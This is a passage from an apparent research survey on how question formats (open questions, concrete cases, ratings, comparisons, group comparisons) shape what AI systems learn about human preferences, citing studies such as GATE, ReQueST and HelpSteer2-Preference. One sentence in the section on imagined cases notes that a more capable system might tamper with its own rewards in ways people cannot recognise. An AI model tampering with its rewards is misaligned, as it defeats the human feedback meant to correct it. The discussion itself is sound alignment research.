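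Adding "ignore gender" to the car's list of candidates would not be enough. A learner's natural default would be to treat someone with this objective as equally likely to pick men or women. If all three candidates start with a probability of 0.33, three answers in favour of women would then lower the probability of "ignore gender" to about 0.15. Yet the people who gave those answers might all want the car to ignore gender and just break ties in the same way. To find out, the designer has to offer "ignore gender" as a third answer.

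The learner also has to know which options people had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. Similarly, if people had to answer without a "treat equally" option, a learner that assumed they had one would interpret their answers as a rejection of equality.

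In one simulation, a person showed a robot how to cross a grid containing lava, but considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so it badly misjudged what the person wanted. In the worst cases, a robot that is wrong about which options a person considered can infer the opposite of the truth.

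Freedman and colleagues also proved that such mistakes can cancel out on average. For this to happen, the person must give the same answer from the real options as from the assumed ones, and the robot must be as likely to assume too many options as too few. The first condition fails when people's favourite answer is missing, because they would have chosen it if they could.

### Finding the missing option

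People mostly choose from the options they are given, even when they can name another. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election about the issue that had mattered most to voters. One group heard five issues and could volunteer another, but only 8% did. Another group answered in their own words, and 43% named an issue not among the five. Few clicks on an "other" button are therefore weak evidence that the list is complete. Designers can first collect written replies and then offer the common answers as options.

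In the kidney example, the missing answer might be a lottery or leaving the decision to experts, which Paulo and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars. Each option should describe its consequences in the same terms. If the option to choose patient A says that patient B goes without a kidney, the lottery option should also say that one patient will go without. A designer can give randomly chosen groups different wordings of the new option. If most people choose it under every wording, neither "longest wait first" nor "most years gained first" is what they want, and the system needs a new candidate objective before it asks anything else. If most people choose it under only one wording, the result reflects the wording more than their views on who should get the kidney.

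## Do concrete cases or open questions draw out more?

Open questions bring out considerations that the designer didn't think of, while concrete cases show what people do when considerations conflict. In the few experiments that compare the two, neither is better overall. If the two competing objectives are already known, a well-chosen case will usually provide more information per minute, but an open question is more likely to show that people want something else.

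### Five minutes with a language model

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct early test. In its method, GATE (generative active task elicitation), a language model questions a person and then predicts that person's answers to new cases. The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. People differ on all three, so the model used, OpenAI's GPT-4, could not have learned each participant's answers in advance.

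GPT-4 asked each participant one kind of question. These examples are shortened from the article topic.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Generated case | Would you read this article on how yoga affects mental health? |
| Yes/no question | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? |
| Open question | Which online communities do you take part in, and what draws you to them? |

Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For the article topic, two more groups labelled existing articles, which the software picked either at random or for variety. Each group had between 19 and 31 people.

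Afterwards, participants answered yes or no to a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of a "yes" from what they had said earlier. Its score on each case was the probability it gave to the participant's actual answer. If it put "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when the participant said no. Li and colleagues calculated the gain from questioning by subtracting the score GPT-4 got without any information about the participant, and they repeated this for every minute of questioning. They reported both the final gain and the area under the curve of gain against time, which is larger when predictions improve early. For example, if one method reaches a gain of 0.10 after the first minute, another reaches it only after the fourth, and both stay there, their areas over five minutes are 0.4 and 0.1.

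GPT-4's questions did better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings when measured by final gain, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. (Li and colleagues count ten settings, although three kinds of question on three topics would make nine.) Yes/no questions did better than paragraphs on every topic, but the difference on the bread topic could be due to chance. Open questions did best for articles, where they significantly outperformed both ways of labelling existing articles. For email addresses, only the generated cases were significantly better than asking nothing.

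This pattern may arise because people have broad reading interests and know them well. An open question can cover several of those interests, while a sample article covers only one. Few people already have a rule for email addresses, so they find out what they think by looking at an example.

The experiment mainly varied the questions, and participants could reply in free text throughout. One participant, asked whether it is ethical to steal bread when the shop is closed and you could afford to pay, said no and added that breaking in would damage the shop. Another, asked about stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice, replied that feeding a family would be acceptable but getting back at the corporation would not. A checkbox would not have recorded either reason. The question types also overlap in the bread topic, since "Is it ethical to steal bread for a starving child?" is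 both a yes/no question and a concrete case.

These results come from one 2023 model, which both asked the questions and made the predictions. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and a model that asks better questions or interprets the replies better could change which kind of question works better.

### What people leave out of their own descriptions

On the email topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but some participants described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted an address ending in .edu.

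People did not expect such gaps in what they wrote. Those who wrote paragraphs about articles rated how well they had covered the important issues at 5.3 on average, on a seven-point scale. After they saw the test cases, the average fell to 3.9. Among those who wrote about the ethics of stealing bread, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

The person who forgot .edu probably didn't think of it. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe how people also leave out outcomes they believe are impossible. Someone instructing a household robot won't forbid it to jump on the table if they assume it can't jump. In their account, people choose instructions that they expect to produce certain outcomes, based on what they believe about the robot.

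In the simplest example, one switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the supervisor has mixed up the switches, any reward that looks right to the supervisor will send the robot to the unsafe state. The supervisor still clearly wants to reach the safe state, so a question about outcomes would work where a question about rewards would fail.

Their robot therefore asks about outcomes. It starts from the reward a person has specified and a model of that person's beliefs, and proceeds in three steps:

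1. It lists the states that the person would expect it never to visit, which may be forbidden or just unlikely, and those that the person would expect it always to visit, which may be goals or just on the way.
2. It looks for a plan that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second.
3. If there is no such plan, it asks about the states that stand in the way, with questions such as "Do I need to avoid this?"

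On simulated grids of up to 144 squares, the robot needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task and grid size. The answers came from a program that was always right, and the robot knew the person's beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer. This form of question still has an advantage over "What should I avoid?", because a person can answer it without having thought of the danger beforehand.

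### Choosing questions by information gain

GPT-4 chose its questions in the GATE experiment by following an instruction to be informative, without calculating what any answer would be worth. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added the calculation. Their system, OPEN, divides the work between a language model and a probability model:

1. The language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
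2. The probability model starts with a range of possible weights for each feature, wider for the features ranked higher.
3. It considers every comparison between two articles that have two of the ten features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. The language model turns this comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
5. The probability model updates the weights from the answer, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the process repeats.

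Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on 255 people in six groups. After five minutes of questions, participants chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. When GPT-4 predicted these choices, open questions worked far better than comparisons because the answers contained more that it could use. But the best results overall came from OPEN's comparisons when the probability model made the predictions, and that model couldn't use open answers. The best question format therefore depended on which model processed the answers.

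One group saw OPEN's comparisons as raw lists of which features each option had, and had to work out what they meant. Predictions for this group were significantly worse, and one participant wrote, "I was thoroughly confused". This supports putting abstract features into concrete form, although the clearer wording and the example articles were introduced together, so either could explain the improvement. Some participants found open questions repetitive, and one felt that the chatbot had its own agenda.

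More recent systems use more careful methods to choose questions or train models to ask them, but researchers have mostly tested these systems on simulated people. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses information gain to choose questions about film preferences. For 200 simulated users, it produced better-rated recommendations than either a model that asked whatever seemed useful or a method based on entropy alone. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) instead adds noise to user profiles and trains a model to ask the questions that would restore them.

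Tests with simulated users may make open questions look more productive than they are with real people. *ProCompNav* (2026), a system for robots that must find a particular object from a vague request, includes a test with 20 real participants. They took a median of 9.25 seconds to answer an open question and 2.69 seconds to answer a yes/no question, and all 20 preferred the yes/no version. Of their open answers, which were in Korean, 89.1% had three words or fewer, whereas the language models that stood in for users wrote at length. GATE similarly warns that GPT-4 playing invented characters predicted which methods would work on real people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions about stealing bread.

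The *ProCompNav* times allow a rough calculation for a learner with two equally likely objectives. Even a perfect open answer, which provides one bit, would yield only about 0.11 bits per second, while a yes/no answer that is right 85% of the time yields about 0.14. An open answer could provide information faster only if yes/no answers were right about 80% of the time or less. If there are many candidate objectives, or if one is missing, an open answer could be worth the extra seconds.

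### Inventing cases before the system acts

A further problem with robots is that the most informative case may be one that nobody wants to happen. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called ReQueST. The system first learns to predict how its environment responds to actions, then uses these predictions to construct imaginary behaviour. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. The system starts to act only when the user is satisfied with the reward model.

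Reddy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a runaway train. In the ordinary training cases, either one track is empty or fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. A consequentialist, who wants the fewest people harmed, and a deontologist, who refuses to steer the train into anyone, agree on all of these cases. They disagree when five people stand on the current track and one person stands on the other. Such cases are rare in the training data, so a system that waited for one might never ask about it.

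ReQueST searches for useful cases in four ways.

| What it searches for | What a label can reveal |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on which several reward models disagree | Which of them is right |
| Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the system takes for good |
| Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | Whether the system recognises danger |
| Behaviour unlike any the user has labelled | Gaps in the training data |

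The search for disagreement is closest to looking for points of divergence, but it misses mistakes that all the reward models share. The search for high rewards can catch those. In one task, an agent had to move up and to the right to reach a goal. The early reward model also gave high ratings to positions beyond the goal, much as the CoinRun agent kept going right. The search for high rewards led straight to the far corner, where the simulated user labelled the behaviour neutral.

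Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, a trap lay far from where the agent started in training but close to where it started in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods were limited to questions about behaviour that had occurred in training, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

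The designers set up the task so that real training behaviour would miss the trap, so the result is less surprising than it looks from the numbers. When they tested the agents from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Imagined cases helped when the new situation differed from training, which is where learned objectives tend to disagree.

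The system also has to balance how informative a case is against how realistic it is. ReQueST looks for the behaviour that maximises

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the behaviour)

A high λ keeps the system's proposed cases close to what it has already seen, while a λ of zero lets it propose cases that could never happen. The navigation task required a λ of zero, because only an impossible jump across the map would reach the trap. In the racing game, realistic cases worked best. The simulated users always knew the right label, however strange the case, so these results probably understate the value of realism for human users.

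Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. The system learned how the arena worked from 160 hours of exploration by twenty contractors. One contractor then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the system and drawing a curve for each to show how good the situation was at each moment. The method produced between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. The ReQueST agent ate only two of the three apples on average, though, while the standard agent ate all three.

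When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with the three labels from the 2019 version, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so there were very few "good" labels, whereas the curves also recorded each approach to an apple. The answer format therefore mattered a great deal, even though the imagined cases came from the same procedure. However, the version with curves also had a hand-written bonus for eating apples, which may explain part of the difference. The contractor was also told how to draw the curves, so the experiment tested how well a format records a known aim rather than how well it uncovers an unsettled one.

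### Changing one feature at a time

A hypothetical case is any invented case. A counterfactual case changes one feature of a case the person has already judged, so any change in the answer should be due to that feature. For example, suppose five people stand on the train's current track and nobody stands on the other. A consequentialist and a deontologist would both divert the train. Adding one person to the empty track makes their answers differ.

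The kidney example shows what the original case adds. Suppose patient A has waited five years, would gain twenty years of life, and has no children. Patient B has waited three years, would gain ten, and has three children. The counterfactual version changes only A's gain, from twenty years to five.

| Objective | Original case | A gains five years instead of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait first | A | A |
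| Most years gained first | A | B |
| Most dependents first | B | B |

A learner that asks only about the changed case can't distinguish "most years gained first" from "most dependents first", because both favour B. If the three objectives are equally likely at first and people pick the favoured patient 85% of the time, the answer "B" gives each of these two a probability of 0.46. If the same person picked A in the original case, the probability of "most years gained first" rises to 0.74 and that of "most dependents first" falls to 0.13. Asking about the original case wouldn't help the learner if waiting time and years gained were the only candidates, but it exposes an explanation that the designer might have overlooked.

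One switch in a person's answers between two cases is still weak evidence. If answers are as stable as in the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, about 15% of people who would normally pick A in both cases will seem to switch when the first case is easy and the second is hard.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Someone who picks A both times may care only about waiting time, or may care about years gained but not enough for this change to matter. Asking about another case, in which A would gain only one year, could show which explanation is right.

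Some features of a case can't be changed alone, because people may infer other features from them. If the designer changes only the number of years A would gain, from twenty to five, people may conclude that A is old or has another illness, and respond to that.

### Supplying details that people would otherwise guess

The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who is asking. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) uses this question to show why two judges may prefer different replies from a language model. The paper proposes attaching follow-up questions and answers that describe the user, so that the judges don't each have to imagine who is asking.

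In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues built a dataset in which the context decides which of two replies is better. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each pair of replies to the same request, along with two contexts that reverse which reply is preferred. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The reply about vitamins and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the reply about sales is better for a student in a business competition.

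When the researchers judged a sample themselves, without seeing the intended answers, they agreed with those answers in 97 of 100 cases that came with a short criterion and in 95 of 100 that came with a description of the situation. For comparison, they report that annotators agree only about 65% of the time on ordinary pairs of replies. This gap overstates how much context helps people, because the 65% comes from other datasets and other annotators, and because GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to write pairs that would be easy to judge once the context was known. A fair test would have the same people judge the same pairs with and without context.

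The evidence on models is more extensive. Without context, every model scored about 50% on the new dataset, as the design intended. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90% when given the short criterion and 75% when given the situation, so stating what matters worked better than leaving the model to infer it. Adding context helped less with predicting real people's votes between chatbot replies. Using likely contexts that GPT-4 guessed from each question and its replies raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the votes from 72% to 77%, but added only one or two percentage points for the models that already agreed most.

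Pitis and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be how much better one reply is than another in the true context. The model's error is then at most

(its error in the true context) + (the difference between its estimates for the true and the guessed context)

Suppose a technical reply is really 2 points better for a doctor. The model would estimate 1.5 for a doctor, but it misidentifies the reader as a patient and estimates −1. Of the 3-point error, 0.5 comes from misjudging what doctors want and 2.5 from misidentifying the reader. More comparisons with no reader specified won't remove that 2.5.

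A context can also determine the answer by itself. Pitis and colleagues point out that a context such as "the preferred reply is B" would make every judgment easy, but someone would first have to know that B was right. In the kidney case, if people were told that the hospital ranks patients by expected benefit, they would strongly agree on the patient who gains more years. Their agreement would show how well they apply the hospital's rule, but the learner would still not know whether they endorse it.

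### What written reasons add

A reason can help tell two rules apart, just as a second case can. In the kidney example with the three children, the answer "B" to the changed case left "most years gained first" and "most dependents first" tied at a probability of 0.46. Suppose the person adds a reason, and that 70% of people who put dependents first would mention the children, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the reason mentions the children, the probability of "most dependents first" rises to 0.86. A reason can also name a factor missing from the description, such as whether a patient has had a transplant before, which no choice between A and B could reveal.

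Some of this information is lost when a language model interprets the replies. If the model misreads one in five replies on whether the children came up, the same report raises the probability of "most dependents first" only to 0.67. Short replies make such errors more likely. "I like tennis articles", to adapt an example from Li and colleagues, could come from someone who follows the professional tour or someone who wants to improve their serve. The feature queries of Basu and colleagues avoid most of this loss by letting people pick a reason from a list, but the list has to contain the right one.

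Open conversation and fixed questions can also give different pictures of the same person. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from casual chats, and the same people completed a standard values questionnaire. The two sets of values agreed moderately, with a correlation of about 0.58. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing the source of each, 75% thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. The chats gave little evidence about values that had never come up. The questionnaire answers also contained errors, and one participant realised she had misread some items only after seeing that the model had inferred her values correctly.

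More basically, the reasons people give may not be the ones behind their choices. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, but the rankings predicted their choices between articles poorly. Some of the shortfall comes from the format, since a ranking doesn't show whether the top feature matters slightly more than the next or ten times as much. OPEN's predictions also got worse when they used only the order of its weights. But people may not know how much each feature matters to them, in which case a longer written answer wouldn't reveal it.

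*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports stronger evidence that people can explain choices they didn't make. Fifty people compared replies from language models. In four trials per person, the experimenters presented the rejected reply as the chosen one and asked the person to justify the choice. Thirty-nine people noticed none of the four swaps, so at least 156 of the 200 swaps went undetected. Some participants gave reasons that fitted the swapped reply. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice without noticing the swap, so their explanations still partly reflected what they had preferred.

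Ordinary annotators don't face such tricks, and people may pay more attention to a kidney patient than to a chatbot's wording. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference. A learner also shouldn't count a choice and its explanation as independent answers, because people may construct the explanation to fit the choice. A safer way to check a stated reason is to change the feature the person cited. If someone says they chose B for the children, the designer can present the same pair without the children and see whether the answer changes.

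### Imagined cases and real decisions

Concrete cases work only if people can see what matters in them. Rahtz and colleagues assume that a person can recognise an unsafe situation, which is reasonable for an agent near a cliff edge. They concede that a more capable system might tamper with its own rewards in ways that people can't recognise. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about decisions with distant consequences, such as how to run a city's public transport. A clip of a system making such decisions would be concrete, but viewers couldn't judge whether it was doing well.

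People may also judge different things in the same scene. When a sensible decision ends badly, one viewer may approve of the decision while another condemns it for the result. Designers can influence which of these people judge through the wording of the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) included candidate questions about which path "reflects better decision-making" and which "has better immediate outcomes".

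With unfamiliar cases, the questions might create the preferences they are meant to measure. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing people who had talked to GPT-4 with people who had only written a paragraph. The two groups gave similar proportions of "yes" answers to the test cases. This suggests that the questions didn't push people in one direction overall, but the averages would look the same if the questions had moved some people towards "yes" and others towards "no".

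Even when a case is familiar and fully described, what people say they would do can differ from what they do when the choice is real. This difference is called hypothetical bias. For example, people may say they would wait patiently for a kidney so that someone else could live longer, but feel differently once they are on the list. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values people express in a questionnaire with the actions they choose in 120 everyday scenarios. This comparison can detect a gap between principles and concrete choices, but it can't measure hypothetical bias because nobody has to carry out the chosen action.

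How much this bias matters depends on what the system is for. A system that recommends articles needs to predict what people will read, so their real behaviour is the better guide. For a system that allocates kidneys, people's behaviour under pressure may be a worse guide than their considered judgment, since few would want it to copy what a frightened patient would do. Designers who need real decisions can sometimes attach small stakes to the question, as Bodenschatz and colleagues did with a few euros, but they can't do this for kidney allocation.

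## Does the format change what the trained system learns?

The format changes the training data, but trained models have differed less than the conflicting answers would suggest. In the most closely matched experiment, reward models trained on ratings of replies scored almost the same as those trained on comparisons of the same replies. But the experiment excluded the pairs that annotators disagreed on most, so the result is weak evidence about what a system learns where two objectives disagree.

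### When ratings and comparisons conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) studied how both formats affected the annotators' answers and the finished model. They had Alpaca-7B, a small, long-outdated language model, write five replies to each of about 5,200 instructions. For 500 pairs of these replies, one group of crowdworkers rated each reply from 1 to 7, while a different group chose the better reply or called the two equal. The researchers pooled three people's answers in each format and compared the ratings within each pair to determine which reply was preferred.

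The two formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs, usually because one produced a preference and the other a tie. The preferences were opposite on about 14% of pairs, close to the 12% that Dsouza and Kovatchev found. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its verdicts differed on 58% of them and were opposite on 9%.

The 59.4% overstates the effect of the format, because different people answered in each format. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well a fourth person's comparison matched the pooled comparison of the other three. They gave half a point when only one of the two answers was "equal", and the average score was 62.7%. The ratings and comparisons score about 63% when matched the same way, so a change of format and a change of person changed the verdicts by about the same amount. But two pooled verdicts should match better than a pooled verdict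 and a single one, so the format probably had some effect of its own.

In a third format, which combined the other two, annotators saw both replies together and rated each. These ratings gave a different verdict from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, although both formats used a scale from 1 to 7. This fits Hsee's finding that people weigh things differently when they see options side by side. Some of these differences would have appeared without any change of format, but nobody collected the separate ratings twice, so we don't know how many.

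### Models judged in the format that trained them

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers because they had too few human ones. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the chosen replies against replies from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

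| How people judged the replies | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Each reward model beat the other when people judged in the format of its training data. The first row is more convincing than the second, where the evidence is thin because 0.7 points is about four instructions out of 553. Ratings may also have been too coarse to show the difference. They produced more ties in the earlier data, and each tie counted as half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50%. Either way, a designer who collects training and test data in the same format cannot tell whether the system has learned what people want or how they answer in that format.

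### The same annotators in both formats

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same replies. For each prompt, three to five annotators rated two replies on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said which reply was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in writing. They could reject both replies but could not declare a tie.

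Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these answers, starting each one from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two replies higher.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
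| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The best models from each format scored within 0.3 points of each other, a gap of about nine tasks if all tasks counted equally. Using the strength of each preference raised the score by 1.2 points, but only with a training method that multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry penalty by 1, 2 or 3, so that a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better". Requiring a wider gap between the two rewards for stronger preferences left the score at 91.5.

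Wang and colleagues think ratings and comparisons contain complementary information. Training on ratings first and comparisons second scored 0.7 points higher than training on ratings alone. Pushing the model's weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage raised the score to 94.1. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, the pooled comparisons still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time.

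Training on the annotators' written reasons did not help. Wang and colleagues trained other models to read both replies and write out a verdict. These models scored 88.1 when trained on the annotators' full reasons and 90.0 when trained only on which reply had won. A designer may learn what an annotator cared about from a reason that is still poor training material, at least in a free-form dataset of about 6,600 tasks.

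The experiment does not show whether rating each reply on its own would have done as well. The annotators saw both replies while rating them and compared them immediately afterwards, so it is not surprising that the strength of their preferences correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness scores.

The filtering matters more for points of divergence. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of tasks with the most widely spread answers and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which raised agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.49 to 0.88. Dropping these tasks makes sense if the answers were careless. But if the answers came from people who wanted different things, the filter removed the cases where the format was most likely to matter. Filtering can also change verdicts, as it did with the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

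### How much each improvement matters

Plain comparisons don't record how much better one option is, and that information also matters when developers choose between whole models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one, and model B has slightly better style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2.

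Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that uses only choices between replies can always find the model people would prefer, because two sets of values can produce the same winner in every comparison and still rank the finished models differently. "Accuracy matters far more than style" and "accuracy and style matter equally" could both fit all the choices in the example, and no number of plain comparisons will reveal the difference.

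Their remedy is to ask annotators how much money an improvement would be worth. They collected such answers for more than 25,000 pairs of replies, and the annotators reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the replies. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices. This test, too, used the same format as the first model's training data, and the second model's training data contained no amounts.

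Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments showed that prices are biased too. A system trained on prices could therefore learn different values from one trained on choices, and the theorem does not show which values are right.

### When a mixture beats either format

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, put ratings and comparisons into one model by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. Every real item has a hidden score. A comparison depends on the difference between two items' scores, and a rating depends on the difference between an item's score and a threshold, which the model learns from the data:

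- chance of preferring B to C: rises with (score of B − score of C)
- chance of rating B favourably: rises with (score of B − threshold)

With only two possible answers, both lines become the Bradley-Terry formula, apart from a change of scale. Suppose the threshold is 0 and two excellent replies have scores of 5 and 6. People will rate the first favourably 99.3% of the time and the second 99.8% of the time, so thumbs-up ratings barely distinguish them. In a direct comparison, people will prefer the second 73% of the time. But comparisons alone cannot show whether either reply is above the threshold.

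Fageot and colleagues proved that the model has a single best fit and that changing one answer can move the scores only by a limited amount, provided the answers are bounded. They then simulated scoring 100 items. When a comparison took as much effort as a rating and the pairs were random, mixing the formats did not help, and comparisons alone did very slightly better.

Mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when several conditions changed together. Each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, a few items had scores far above the rest, and errors about the best items counted most. The learner collected the ratings first and used them to pick promising items to compare. In the most favourable case, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 for either format alone to more than 0.9 for the mix. It stayed near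 0.9 whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget.

That case had a budget of 100,000 units. Using half of it for ratings would give 500 ratings of every item, which Fageot and colleagues concede is unrealistic if they all come from one person. The comparisons-only learner also had no earlier answers to help it choose pairs, so part of the gain may come from better questions. Still, the conditions suit AI training fairly well, because training pushes a system towards whatever its reward model scores highest, so the system will exploit mistakes at the top of the scale.

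### Agents trained on simulated answers

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared more formats than anyone else who trained agents on the answers. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions, and trained agents on each in ten environments, mostly robot movement and driving. The two descriptive formats generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task.

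In these simulations, a "description" was the average true reward for a cluster of similar moments, while a rating was a single number from 1 to 10 covering up to 50 steps. The simulated describer therefore gave the agent more precise information than a person could. The ranking of formats may reflect how Metz and colleagues defined them more than how the formats would work with people.

Theory gives a different ranking. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons rule out more possible rewards than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration shows only that one route is at least as good as others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can show which of any two routes is better. The proof assumes a full set of error-free answers, so it does not predict which format works best with a limited number of human answers.

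Noisy answers harm training less than one might expect when the aim is clear. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the movements of simulated robots. They often gave different ratings to movements that had earned similar rewards, yet agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

### Comparing groups instead of pairs

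Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get more from each answer by letting people compare groups of short clips of a robot. Their interface arranges the clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The user selects two groups and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the system turns that answer into eight preferences between pairs of clips.

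Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, spending 21 minutes using groups and 21 minutes using pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and a smaller share of them were wrong (10.8% compared with 12.8%). Robots trained using groups scored 61% higher on average, but with ten participants this difference was not statistically significant. Participants found groups more efficient but harder to use, and one called them "more cognitively demanding".

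If every preference were independent, these figures would mean that grouping provides about twice as much information per minute. For a learner choosing between two equally likely objectives, an answer with a 12.8% error rate provides 0.45 bits and one with a 10.8% error rate provides 0.51 bits, and grouping yields 1.87 times as many preferences per minute. But one mistaken judgement about two groups can produce several wrong preferences, so the real advantage is smaller.

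The simulations suggest that the number of preferences explains much of the benefit. When Kompatscher and colleagues allowed each method the same number, groups chosen by an algorithm did worse than pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user that could see each group's true average reward did better than pairs, but not significantly.

### Cost per answer

Bansal and colleagues paid crowdworkers $18 an hour and spent about $1,000 on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. Ignoring platform fees, each answer cost about 17 cents and took about 33 seconds on average. They did not give separate times for ratings and comparisons.

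At that price, a learner that asks until one of two objectives reaches a probability of 0.97 would spend about 50 cents if 85% of answers are right and about $7 if 60% are. Accuracy matters more than speed. An answer that is right 70% of the time provides about four times as much information as one that is right 60% of the time, so a slower format can cost less overall. Spending more on answers doesn't help if the format misleads people in the same way every time.

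Repeated items cost little by comparison. The 20 repeats per person that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would cost $3.40 at this rate. But they would have been awkward to fit in, because the 13 people who made comparisons for Bansal and colleagues gave about 154 answers each on average, and repeating 8% of those would give only 12 repeats. Commercial data is much more expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. Repeating 5% to 8% of the items would use $25,000 to $40,000 of that.

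Lambert also writes that developers often collect preferences on a five- or eight-point scale, then reduce them to a win or loss for training. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that this discards information developers have already paid for.

Choosing better pairs can save more comparisons than changing the format. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items. Their best method matched items in rounds, as in a chess tournament, and needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons. The usual method, random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to do better. They call their rule for choosing pairs "information gain", but it measures only how unpredictable the answer is. It therefore gives its top score to two identical items, the same flaw that Bıyık and colleagues found in volume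 removal. The rule worked in a simulation where every item had a definite value, but it might waste many questions on people who have no settled preference.

### When people do not fit the formula

Reward models usually rest on the assumption that each reply has one score and that the scores explain every choice. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that when this is false, the model learns the set of scores whose predictions come closest to people's choices, averaged over the pairs in the data. A pair that appears often therefore has more influence on the scores than a rare one.

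For example, suppose people prefer reply A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. This could happen if they judge the first two pairs by clarity but notice an error in A when they compare it with C. No set of scores fits all three results. The next table shows the closest fit for two mixtures of training data. In each mixture, A–B pairs are as common as B–C pairs.

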